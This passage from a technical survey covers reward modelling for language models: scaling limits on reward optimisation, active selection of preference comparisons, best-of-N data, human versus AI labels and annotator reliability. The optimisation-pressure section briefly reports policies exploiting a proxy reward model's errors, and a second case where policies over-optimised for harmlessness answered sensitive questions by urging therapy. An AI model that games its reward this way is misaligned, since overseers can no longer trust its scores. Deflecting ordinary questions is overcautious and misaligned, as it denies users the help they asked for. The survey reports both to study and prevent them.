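Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed such a formula. They treat policy training as a selection problem. There is a large pool of possible outputs, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each output is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The policy sees the results of M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and picks an output. Its average divergence from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards can be at most K.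 Then

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where the gain is the average true reward of the chosen output minus the average reward of the pool. Ignoring constants, the achievable gain grows as the square root of either K or ln M, whichever is smaller.

The data limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs. The rewards are independent, so the comparisons contain no information about any other output, and choosing an uncompared one gives an average result. Even a policy that knew every compared output's reward exactly could do no better than pick the best of 2M. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also applies to best-of-n sampling.

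The proof for p = 1 and σ = 1 is short. Let Z be the best compared output's lead over the average, or zero if they are all below average. For any positive t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × lead) over the 2M outputs. Each term in that sum has an average of e^(t²/2), so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2M)e^(t²/2). The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials. Taking logarithms therefore gives

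average Z ≤ ln(1 + 2M)/t + t/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln(1 + 2M)), where it equals √(2 ln(1 + 2M)).

Divergence limits the gain for a similar reason. A policy with divergence K can concentrate on roughly one in every e^K of the starting policy's outputs. This can do no better than choosing the best of e^K random outputs, which gains at most √(2 ln e^K) = √(2K) standard deviations. If K is 5, the policy is in effect choosing from about 148 outputs and gains at most 3.2 standard deviations.

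| Comparisons | Highest gain if p = 1 | Highest gain if p = 0.001 | K at which the two limits are equal if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9σ | 1.5σ | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.5σ | 2.5σ | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 4.9σ | 3.3σ | 12.2 |

Aouad and colleagues use p as a rough stand-in for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. The most generous assumption is p = 1, which makes every compared output a possible answer to every prompt. With p = 1, going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the data limit by about one standard deviation, and raising it by another standard deviation would take about 23 million comparisons. If p is 0.001, the limit is the same as with p = 1 and a dataset one thousandth the size.

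They also proved that a policy can get reasonably close to the limit. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) outputs once reveals their complete order. With 1,000 comparisons, this ranks 44 outputs, the best of which is on average 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with the limit of 3.9. When p = 1, the ratio of the limit to the achievable gain falls towards √2 as the dataset and the permitted divergence grow. If annotators make errors as in the Bradley-Terry model, outputs can be ranked by the share of comparisons they win. These errors average out as the dataset grows, because each output is compared with more opponents.

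The theory's most doubtful assumption is that comparisons contain no information about outputs outside the dataset, since a reward model is useful only if it can score new outputs. If five features determine the reward, a few hundred comparisons can order any number of outputs. The formula limits the gain from six comparisons to 2.3 standard deviations, but CRED used six human comparisons to learn a reward that had a correlation of 0.97 with the true one, which would be enough to choose well among thousands of paths. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the formula describes language reward models.

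### The test with 300,000 simulated labels

Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users, had a small language model write 600 answers to each, and divided the answers into 300 pairs per prompt. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled the pairs. They then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

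To test each proxy, they generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They used the proxy to pick the best of n answers, for values of n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. They also tried giving each answer a probability that rises exponentially with its proxy score, which imitates ideal reinforcement learning without training a policy.

In a noisy condition, the gold reward model's scores set the probability of each label through the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The table shows R², the share of the variation in peak gold scores that each curve explains, for four of their ten settings:

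| Proxy parameters | Labels | Method | √ln M | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Error-free | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Error-free | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The case for √ln M over ln M is much weaker. With error-free labels, statistical tests favoured √ln M for the two larger proxies but could not separate the two curves for the smallest. The curves are hard to tell apart over this range because each can be fitted with any starting level and slope. They differ more on larger datasets. Extending the dataset from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 59% as much gain as extending it from 600 to 300,000 if √ln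 M is right, and 74% as much if ln M is right. Because the starting level and slope are free, the fits test the shape of the curve, not the specific limits of 3.9 or 4.9 standard deviations.

The rewards in the experiment did not quite match the normal distribution that the theory assumes. On four prompts that the researchers examined, the gold scores had longer tails on the low side. The curve still fitted, which suggests that the law doesn't depend on exact normality.

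The dataset's structure makes the numbers harder to apply elsewhere. Each prompt had 300 pairs, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts, and one with 10,000 comparisons would cover about 33. InstructGPT's dataset had far fewer comparisons per prompt but covered 33,000 prompts. Aouad and colleagues enlarged their dataset only by adding prompts, so part of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. A developer who collected one comparison for each of 10,000 prompts might get quite different results.

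This experiment used no human labels. Human annotators make errors that the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't describe, and some of these don't average out. The researchers also used the gold reward model to find the best n for each proxy, which a developer with only human comparisons cannot do. They leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

### How hard to optimise

Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the optimisation pressure, K, as the dataset grows, in proportion to ln(pM). With a smaller K, the policy misses improvements that the data could support, and with a larger one it risks exploiting the proxy's errors. In best-of-n sampling, K is about ln n − 1 for large n. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify choosing from up to ten times as many answers under the upper limit, but only about three times as many under the gain that Aouad and colleagues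 proved achievable.

The rule describes how K should grow but gives no reliable starting value. Developers also cannot copy a value of K from one method to another, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. In their experiments, penalising divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The penalty limited K but did not improve the policy at a given K.

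Developers can look for the safe range by scoring the policy during training with a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons. The Anthropic team split its human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained policies against one model while scoring their outputs with both. The two scores agreed closely at first but later diverged, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the first reward model. Larger reward models were more robust. This check leaves only half the data for each reward model, and it misses any mistake that both halves share.

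Bakshi and Bose instead used 100 ranked pairs to estimate the reward model's errors on the planner's own candidates, and limited the search based on that estimate. On the drawer and plate tasks, this kept 86% to 94% of the starting policy's return. It was the safest remedy they tried, but it restricted the search too much where searching would have helped. The rankings came from the true reward. In real use, a person would have to supply them, and the check cannot detect a bias that this person shares with the original annotators.

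Whether a planner can search safely also depends on how well the labelled pairs cover the candidates it considers. Bakshi and Bose proved a guarantee for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The number of labels it requires grows in proportion to how widely the planner's candidates vary relative to the labelled pairs. This is why it helps to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs.

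A policy can be over-optimised for one quality and under-optimised for another. At one stage, many of Anthropic's policies answered any remotely sensitive question by urging the user to seek therapy or other professional help. Their harmlessness scores had reached the upper edge of the range in the human comparisons, while their helpfulness scores were still well inside it. More harmlessness comparisons of the same kind might not have fixed this, because the team had asked annotators to pick the more harmful answer, which made it hard for the policies to learn how to explain tactfully why a request was harmful.

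## Choosing which comparisons to pay for

A reward model learns little from more comparisons of a kind it can already predict, so developers have looked for ways to get more information from each judgement. They can choose which outputs to generate, which two to show, and whether a person or an AI model should judge the pair.

### How active selection works

Active selection needs an estimate of what the reward model has not yet learned. A common way to get one is to give the network several heads, which are small output layers that each produce their own score while sharing the rest of the network. On outputs like those that annotators have already compared, the heads learn to make similar predictions. On unfamiliar outputs their predictions differ, because no votes have pulled them together. The procedure then repeats four steps:

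1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt.
2. For every possible pair of answers, each head predicts the chance that an annotator would prefer the first.
3. The software calculates how informative a vote on each pair would be, for example from the variance of the heads' predictions, and sends the best pair to an annotator.
4. The annotator's choice trains the heads, and the cycle starts again.

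Christiano and colleagues selected video clips this way in 2017, and it made the results worse in some of their tasks. The formula in step 3 matters a lot because an average prediction of 50% can mean two different things. Suppose a prompt asks whether a comment expresses a positive or negative sentiment. The first two pairs of answers below come from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), and the percentages are invented for illustration.

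| Pair of answers | Chance of the first winning, according to four heads | Average | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| "Positive" and "Neutral" | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| "Positive" and a pancake recipe | 98%, 98%, 98%, 98% | 98% | 0 bits |

All four heads give the two answers in the first pair an even chance, so the vote can't show which heads are more accurate. In the second pair, two heads strongly favour one answer and two strongly favour the other. If the annotator picks "Positive", the two heads that predicted this become nine times as credible as the other two. The expected information from a vote is the entropy (unpredictability, in bits) of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. For the second pair, that is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

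In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared this information-gain formula with two simpler ones on 12 simulated control tasks with simulated labels. The entropy formula picks the pair with the most even average prediction, so it gives the first two pairs in the table the same score. The disagreement formula uses only which output each sampled model predicts will win. Four heads at 51%, 51%, 49% and 49% would therefore count as completely divided, although a vote would carry almost no information. Zhou and Biyik tried each formula with five ways of estimating uncertainty. Information gain was the only formula with which all five did at least about as well as random selection.

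### Twenty thousand choices against 200,000

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested active selection on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They used 200,000 training prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects, with one comparison per prompt. They simulated all the labels. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices scored both answers, and the software drew a winner at random with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry model. They used the same simulator to measure how often the trained policy's answer beat the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts.

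The team compared four ways of collecting the choices:

| Scheme | Source of the answers | Choice of pair | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Random | Once, after all the choices are in |
| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced every 25,600 choices | Random | From scratch after every 25,600 choices |
| Online | Current policy, 16 answers per prompt | Random two of the 16 | After every 64 choices |
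| Information-directed | Current policy, 16 answers per prompt | Pair with the highest variance across 100 heads | After every 64 choices |

Each of the 100 heads added the output of a small, fixed random network to that of a second network trained on the choices. Where there are choices to learn from, the second network can learn to cancel the random output. Elsewhere the random output remains, so the heads' predictions differ. These additions made the reward model less than 5% larger.

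With fewer than 20,000 choices, the information-directed policy matched an offline policy trained on 200,000. Two changes produced this tenfold reduction. Online collection replaces the starting model's answers with fresh ones, so the choices are between answers like those the policy currently gives. Information-directed collection keeps the 16 fresh answers but selects the pair to compare by uncertainty. Both changes improved the results substantially, so a developer who already collects comparisons on the latest policy should expect active selection to reduce the number of choices needed by less than tenfold.

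The online gain also depended on a change to the training method. With earlier online methods, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal, so that an answer with an even chance of winning is slightly reinforced instead of ignored. They also found that updating the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model, was much less efficient.

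The paper's estimate of a thousandfold saving in choices is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each scheme's results and projected that a million information-directed choices would match a billion offline ones. Their offline data stopped at 200,000 choices, so the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many choices as they tested. The fitted formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%.

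The saving may be less than tenfold with human annotators, because the simulator's errors followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the simulator applied one consistent standard to all 200,000 prompts. However, the selected pairs might suit human annotators quite well, since the high-variance pairs in the published examples differ in meaning or reasoning, while the low-variance pairs have the same meaning and almost the same wording.

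### Close calls or clear differences

Uncertainty about the size of the score gap between two outputs matters less if the only question is which output is better. Zhao and Jun (2026) base a method for selecting comparisons on this observation in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. Suppose the data place the score gap for one pair between 0.5 and 3.5, and for another between −0.2 and 0.4. The first range is five times as wide, but it lies entirely above zero, so the order is settled. The second range includes zero, so that pair needs more votes.

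Their simpler algorithm always asks about the pair with the largest value of

remaining uncertainty = half the width of the range − |estimated gap|.

This is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 for the first pair and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for the second. Many earlier methods use only the width, so they would choose the first pair.

A method that stops asking about settled pairs can need far fewer votes than one that keeps all the ranges equally narrow. Suppose 100 pairs each test a different feature, and the true gap is 1 in 99 of them and 0.1 in the last. At a 5% error rate, the 99 pairs need 11 votes each and the last needs about 1,080. The method that stops asking about settled pairs would need about 2,170 votes in total, compared with about 108,000 for the other. Zhao and Jun proved more generally that, with d features and one small gap ε, the number of votes grows as d + 1/ε² with their algorithm and as d/ε² with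 the width-based one, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

They also proved a guarantee for a second algorithm, which plans its votes in rounds. With high probability it orders every pair in a fixed list correctly, and the main term in the number of votes is proportional to

ρ* = the smallest achievable value, over all ways of dividing up the votes, of the largest (uncertainty/gap)² among the pairs.

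Here the uncertainty is the standard error of a pair's estimated gap, scaled to one vote. A list of clear-cut pairs has a small ρ*, so the guarantee requires few votes for it, whereas earlier guarantees were based on the worst case. Zhao and Jun showed that, if the true gaps are bounded, no equally reliable method can improve on the ρ* term by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The full guarantee has other terms, including one for an initial round of votes, which grows roughly as d². It also requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features.

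Ordering every pair correctly takes many votes on near-ties. In the example, half of the 2,170 votes go to the pair where a mistake does the least harm, so someone training a chatbot might prefer to use them elsewhere.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found that pairs with large differences in quality worked better for training language models. They had 30 open models answer each prompt, used a reward model with several heads to estimate the quality of the answers, and selected one pair per prompt. A large language model then scored both answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following, so the labels are AI-generated. The researchers used each resulting dataset to train a reward model and, separately, to train a policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy from the comparisons without a reward model.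 The table shows the improvement over the same 8-billion-parameter starting model, in percentage points.

| Pair selected | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two answers that may each be the best | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| A probable best and a probable worst answer | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | +12.0 | +33.9 |
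| Always a small and a large Qwen model | +13.7 | +10.0 |

The researchers treat differences of at least 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models as meaningful. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair produced worse policies than choosing at random and gave reward models no clear benefit. Methods that look for the best answer often paired two strong answers, which left little contrast to learn from. Always pairing the same two Qwen models needed no judge and worked well for policies, but the lack of variety produced a poor reward model.

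The paper's main result, that one sixth of the labels can give equal or better results, applies to policies. With the two methods that favour large differences, policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons outperformed policies trained on 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons, only about one third fewer, to match training on the full dataset without active selection. The method also has to generate 30 answers per prompt, so it makes sense only where labels are the main expense.

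The two papers give different advice partly because they use votes differently. Zhao and Jun can ask about the same pair repeatedly until the order is clear. Melikidze and colleagues collect one label per pair, and a single vote on a near-tie is almost random. DPO also makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, so a policy can learn from a strong contrast even when the winner was predictable.

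### Taking the best of N answers

Developers can also create comparisons with large differences in quality without estimating uncertainty. They generate N answers, find the best, and record it as preferred over either the worst answer or a random one from the rest. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison.

The choice of N changes the scores that a reward model learns, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. The mathematics is simplest if the rejected answer is a separate random draw. Let F be the share of the generating model's answers that a given answer beats. The other N − 1 answers are all worse with probability F^(N−1), so the answer turns up as a winner N × F^(N−1) times as often as it turns up in ordinary sampling. With unlimited data, Bradley-Terry training recovers the logarithm of this ratio:

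score = (N − 1) ln F + a constant.

The learned scores rank the answers correctly, but the gap between two scores depends on how many answers lie between them, not on how much better one answer is. With N = 2, an answer at the 90th percentile scores 0.59 above the median answer, and the median scores 1.6 above an answer at the 10th percentile. With N = 16, these gaps become 8.8 and 24. In practice the rejected answer comes from the same batch as the winner, but Pukdee and colleagues proved that as N grows, the learned gaps still approach those of the simple case, or of a similar one for best-against-worst pairs.

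A larger N produces wider gaps, which are easier to learn from a small dataset, but it also reduces variety. Nearly every comparison then includes one of the very best answers or, with best-against-worst pairs, one of the best and one of the worst. Answers of middling quality are rarely compared with each other. The researchers' earlier work described the same conflict between margin and connectivity.

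In a simulation with an artificial reward, larger values of N gave higher accuracy when there were few comparisons, but with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. In another test, which used answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and labels from the Skywork-Reward-V2 model, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 matched 8,192 with N = 2, and the smaller N never did better.

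This fourfold saving is in recorded comparisons and may not reduce human work. Finding the best of N answers through a knockout tournament takes N − 1 comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues suggest an annotator could do it in about log₂ N, but that is the number of rounds. With 16 answers there are 4 rounds and 15 comparisons, so picking 2,048 winners would take 30,720 comparisons. A large N saves human effort only if people can pick out the best option at a glance, as they might with images.

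The gaps depend on which answers lie in between, so developers can also widen the gaps they care about by changing the mix of answers. On a safety dataset, accuracy improved with a larger share of low-scoring answers and fell with a larger share of high-scoring ones. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of mediocre answers between the harmful and the acceptable ones.

### When random choice does as well

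Active selection can work with human judgements. The pairs that CRED designed clearly beat random ones on one of its two robot tasks, but CRED had to learn only a few weights for each participant. Results were less encouraging with crowd-sourced choices and neural networks. In their main experiments, Zhou and Biyik gave each reward model 8 initial comparisons, then used it to select 60 more from a pool of 150,000. The labels were simulated, with 5% to 15% of them wrong. Active selection clearly beat random choice for three of the five ways of estimating uncertainty. It gave no statistically clear benefit with the researchers' own method, which was among the most accurate even with random pairs. When they used choices from crowd-sourced annotators instead, none of the five active methods beat its random counterpart, and none of the reward models predicted the choices well.

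Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which a single reward function cannot represent. If half of them prefer a fast run and half prefer a steady one, a vote between a fast clip and a steady clip mostly shows which kind of annotator answered. The software still treats that vote as evidence about one shared reward. CRED avoided this problem by learning from one person at a time.

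Other explanations are possible. The selected pairs may have looked identical to people, as they often did in Hejna and Sadigh's experiments. If so, the answers would have been close to random. The reward model may also have fit the choices badly, which would have made it poor at selecting the next question. The experiment cannot separate these causes.

Selecting comparisons may help little, even with AI judges, if the outputs are already fresh and varied. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on policies of up to 7 billion parameters, trained with an online version of DPO. The active method first picked prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable, then pairs with a large difference in the reward implied by the policy. It gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs across several AI judges, from a small reward model to GPT-5,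 and took about 20 times as long per round.

They suggest that pretrained models need only slight adjustment and that random pairs of the policy's own answers already provide enough variety. Active selection did help in one case, when they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to be harmless. Some runs with random pairs badly damaged the model's general abilities, and active selection prevented this. With stronger models, the benefit mostly disappeared.

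The tenfold saving at Google DeepMind does not contradict this result, because the two teams tested different methods. Asghari and colleagues trained a separate reward model and measured its uncertainty with 100 heads, while Oh and colleagues had no direct measure of a reward model's uncertainty. Neither team used human annotators. Until someone repeats such a comparison with people, a developer can protect a budget by choosing some pairs at random to check whether active selection is helping. The random pairs also make a fairer test set, since selected pairs are not typical of the answers users see.

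### Human votes, AI labels or both

If an AI label costs a hundredth as much as a human vote, buying fewer human votes may be the best way to stretch a budget. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI labels at equal cost. They estimated that a human-labelled comparison cost $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers. An AI-labelled comparison cost about 1 cent for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries, including generating the text.

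| Budget | Human comparisons | AI-labelled helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested |

The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred answers and then with DPO. An AI judge compared the models' answers with reference answers. At every budget up to $1,000, AI-labelled data did at least as well as human data. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or got worse.

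Human data matched AI-labelled data only on helpfulness, and only at $13,000. At that price, 10,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed explicit guidelines, produced better results than the best AI-labelled data for two of the three models. On summaries, human data never matched AI-labelled data. One model, Qwen 2.5, won 41% of comparisons before any training, 20% after training on $300 worth of human data, and 52% after training on $13,000 worth.

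Human preference data could also be worse than no data. All three models performed worse after training on SHP, whose preference labels come from Reddit scores. Restricting the topics and filtering by score did not fix this.

The study does not isolate the value of human labels, because the human-labelled and AI-labelled datasets also contained different answers. The summaries in the human dataset date from OpenAI's 2020 project, while a much newer model wrote the AI-labelled ones, and the policies learned to imitate the summaries they were trained on. An AI judge may also favour policies trained on another AI's choices, although on 50 comparisons per task the judge agreed with two of the researchers about as often as the two agreed with each other. The study did not train separate reward models, so it does not show how many AI labels would replace one human label in training them.

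The price ratio also depends heavily on the task. Christiano and colleagues estimated a cost of $36 for 5,000 comparisons of short video clips, or 0.7 cents each, which is less than Banerjee and colleagues paid for an AI label. At that rate, AI labels may not save money on quick visual judgements.

Simply pooling human and AI-labelled data generally gave worse results than using the better source alone. The mixtures split $13,000 between the two, with at least 95% going to human data. For summaries by the Llama model, AI-labelled data reached a 72% win rate and human data 59%, while every mixture scored between 52% and 56%. Human work was far more valuable in the Skywork project, where Liu and colleagues' annotators corrected examples that then guided millions of AI labels.

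*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) explains why a small amount of expensive data can be necessary. It studies a related problem in which two AI models each guess an unknown value, such as a message's politeness on a numerical scale. A person can say which guess is closer for a low price, or provide the true value for a higher one. The goal is to estimate a statistic about the whole population, such as how strongly hedging words are associated with politeness, rather than to train a reward model.

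Dong and colleagues proved that some true values are necessary. If a message's true score is 5 and two models predict 8 and 9, a person comparing the predictions would correctly prefer 8, but that preference would not reveal that both are too high. Preferences are worth buying only when they add enough information for their price. If a preference costs 1 and a true value costs 10, a budget of 1,000 could buy 100 true values, or 50 true values and 500 preferences. Their method uses an initial set of fully labelled examples to estimate which split would give the most precise result. It can also assign the more expensive true-value labels to the cases where they help most.

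For a reward model, human votes are the expensive data and AI labels are the cheap data. If an AI judge consistently prefers long answers, a few hundred human votes on pairs of answers with different lengths could reveal this, but more labels from the same judge cannot. A small budget for human votes is better spent this way than on adding a few hundred ordinary comparisons to a large AI-labelled dataset.

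## Annotator disagreement and limited attention

A preference vote is more useful if a second annotator, or the same annotator on another day, would give the same answer. Calculations of how many votes a reward model needs usually treat all votes as equally useful.

### How reliable one vote is

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often two people picked the same summary. On summaries from one of their models, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, cite lower agreement rates from two other projects, 63% for Anthropic's comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness and 60% for music.

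People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where only one answer in each pair drew on stored personal information. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The other 32% were not all reversals, because switching to "about the same" also counted as a change. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

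Self-agreement can show how much of the disagreement between people is noise and how much comes from stable differences in taste. If annotators match their own earlier choices no more often than they match other people's, most of the disagreement is noise. The 68% and 73–77% figures come from different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show whether noise or taste is the more common cause. A developer could find out by giving the same annotators some comparisons twice.

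Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a public dataset in which people rate chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated, and in 20% of these pairs the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

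The researchers then examined 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the prompt and answer were the same both times. They attributed 25 to people having no real preference, as with the greeting, and 14 to people forming a judgement on the spot. In one of those 14, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another. These labels are interpretations of the content, since nobody asked the raters what they were thinking.

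### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is hard to compare between projects because it depends on the number of options. When Ziegler and colleagues asked for the most positive of four passages, a researcher and an annotator agreed only 44% of the time. But two people choosing at random among four options would agree 25% of the time, compared with 50% for two options. A measure called kappa corrects for this:

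kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For Ziegler and colleagues' 44% agreement on four-way choices, it is (0.44 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.25. For Anthropic's 63% on two-way choices, it is (0.63 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.26. The two projects' annotators were therefore about equally reliable, although their raw agreement differed by 19 points.

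Chance agreement also rises when one answer is much more common than the other. If two annotators each label chatbot replies at random, calling 90% of them safe, they will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Raw agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of only 0.17. In comparisons, developers can keep chance agreement at 50% by randomising which output appears first.

For two-way choices, kappa is also simply related to accuracy. Suppose each vote has the same probability p of picking the better output, defined as the one most annotators would choose, and that errors are independent. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and kappa is (2p − 1)².

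| Raw agreement | Kappa | Share of votes that pick the better output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 72% |
| 63% | 0.26 | 75% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 84% |
| 77% | 0.54 | 87% |

### How averaging improves ratings

Basic kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious, so it is poorly suited to numerical ratings, where 70 and 72 are nearly the same answer. Researchers often instead use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. The rest comes from harsh and lenient raters, individual tastes and carelessness.

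Broukhim and colleagues found an intraclass correlation of 0.241 for one person's rating of a written chatbot answer on a 100-point scale, so only about a quarter of the variation in ratings reflected differences between answers that raters agreed on. This figure depends partly on which answers were rated, since adding some terrible ones would raise it even if the raters stayed the same. It may also understate how reliably the same people would compare two answers, because a harsh rater who gives both low scores can still choose the better one.

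Averaging several raters' scores makes them more reliable. The differences between items stay the same, while averaging over k raters divides the rest of the variation by k. If one rater has reliability r, the reliability of the average is therefore r/(r + (1 − r)/k), which is usually written as the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of k raters = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.241, three raters have a reliability of 0.723/1.482, or about 0.49.

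| Raters | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.74 |
| 29 | 0.90 |

A reliability of 0.74 means the averages from two separate panels of nine would correlate at about 0.74. The number of raters needed depends heavily on the task. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), at least three people graded how useful each document was as a search result. A second panel's grades had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the first panel's.

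The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, but errors often have a common cause, such as a preference for long answers. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.2, averaging nine raters reduces error only as much as averaging about 3.5 independent ones, and no panel, however large, can do better than five independent raters. The intraclass correlation can't detect this problem, because it can't distinguish a bias that all raters share from a real difference in quality.

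### More pairs or more votes per pair

Suppose a developer can afford 9,000 votes, each with a 73% chance of being correct. Two annotators with this accuracy would agree 61% of the time, so the task is fairly hard. The developer could collect one vote on each of 9,000 pairs, or three votes on each of 3,000 pairs and record the majority choice.

A majority vote of three is correct with probability p²(3 − 2p), which is 82% here. We can compare the two plans by counting each correct winner as +1 and each wrong one as −1. Over n pairs, the total averages n(2p − 1), with random variation of order √n. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about √n × (2p − 1), and its square, n(2p − 1)², is a rough measure of how much a reward model can learn from the dataset.

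| Votes per pair | Pairs | Recorded winners that are correct | Pairs × (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 73% | about 1,900 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 82% | about 1,230 |
| 5 | 1,800 | 87% | about 1,010 |

If the signal from a pair is measured by (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that a single vote is correct, single votes give more signal per vote than repeated votes whenever p is above 50%. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows that taking a majority of three votes multiplies 2p − 1 by 1 + 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1.5. The signal from each pair therefore rises by a factor of at most 1.5² = 2.25, but collecting it takes three times as many votes. The disadvantage of repeated votes is smallest when p is close to 50%.

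Experiments on related tasks support the calculation. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, trained three kinds of language model on four tasks, including detecting offensive posts and answering questions about news articles. They had a budget of 12,000 labels from crowdworkers. In every case, 12,000 examples with one label each gave better results than 4,000 examples with three. On offensive posts, average accuracy was 81.5% with single labels and 80.4% with the majority vote of three labels.

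As a compromise, they also labelled 10,000 examples once, trained a model, found the 1,000 labels it fit worst, and bought two more labels for each of those examples. This was slightly better than single labels throughout, by 0.1 points on offensive posts and 0.4 points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Most people agree on the answers in these tasks, unlike in many preference comparisons, so the gain might differ for a reward model.

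Developers can identify careless annotators even when each example gets only one vote. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan and Lipton (2017) estimated each worker's quality from how often that worker disagreed with the model being trained, and gave more weight to the better workers. They proved that when worker quality is above a threshold, labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples several times.

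### When the calculation fails

Much of the loss from repeated votes comes from keeping only the majority's choice. A 3–0 vote and a 2–1 vote produce the same recorded winner, although the first is stronger evidence. If the developer trains on all 9,000 votes separately, the 3,000-pair dataset loses much less, and its main disadvantage is covering fewer prompts. Repeated votes also make more sense if producing a new pair is expensive, as with a long robot run.

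A majority vote can increase errors if most annotators miss a flaw. Suppose an answer contains a false claim that only 30% of annotators notice, and the other 70% prefer the answer for its style. A single vote is correct 30% of the time, but a majority of three is correct only 22% of the time.

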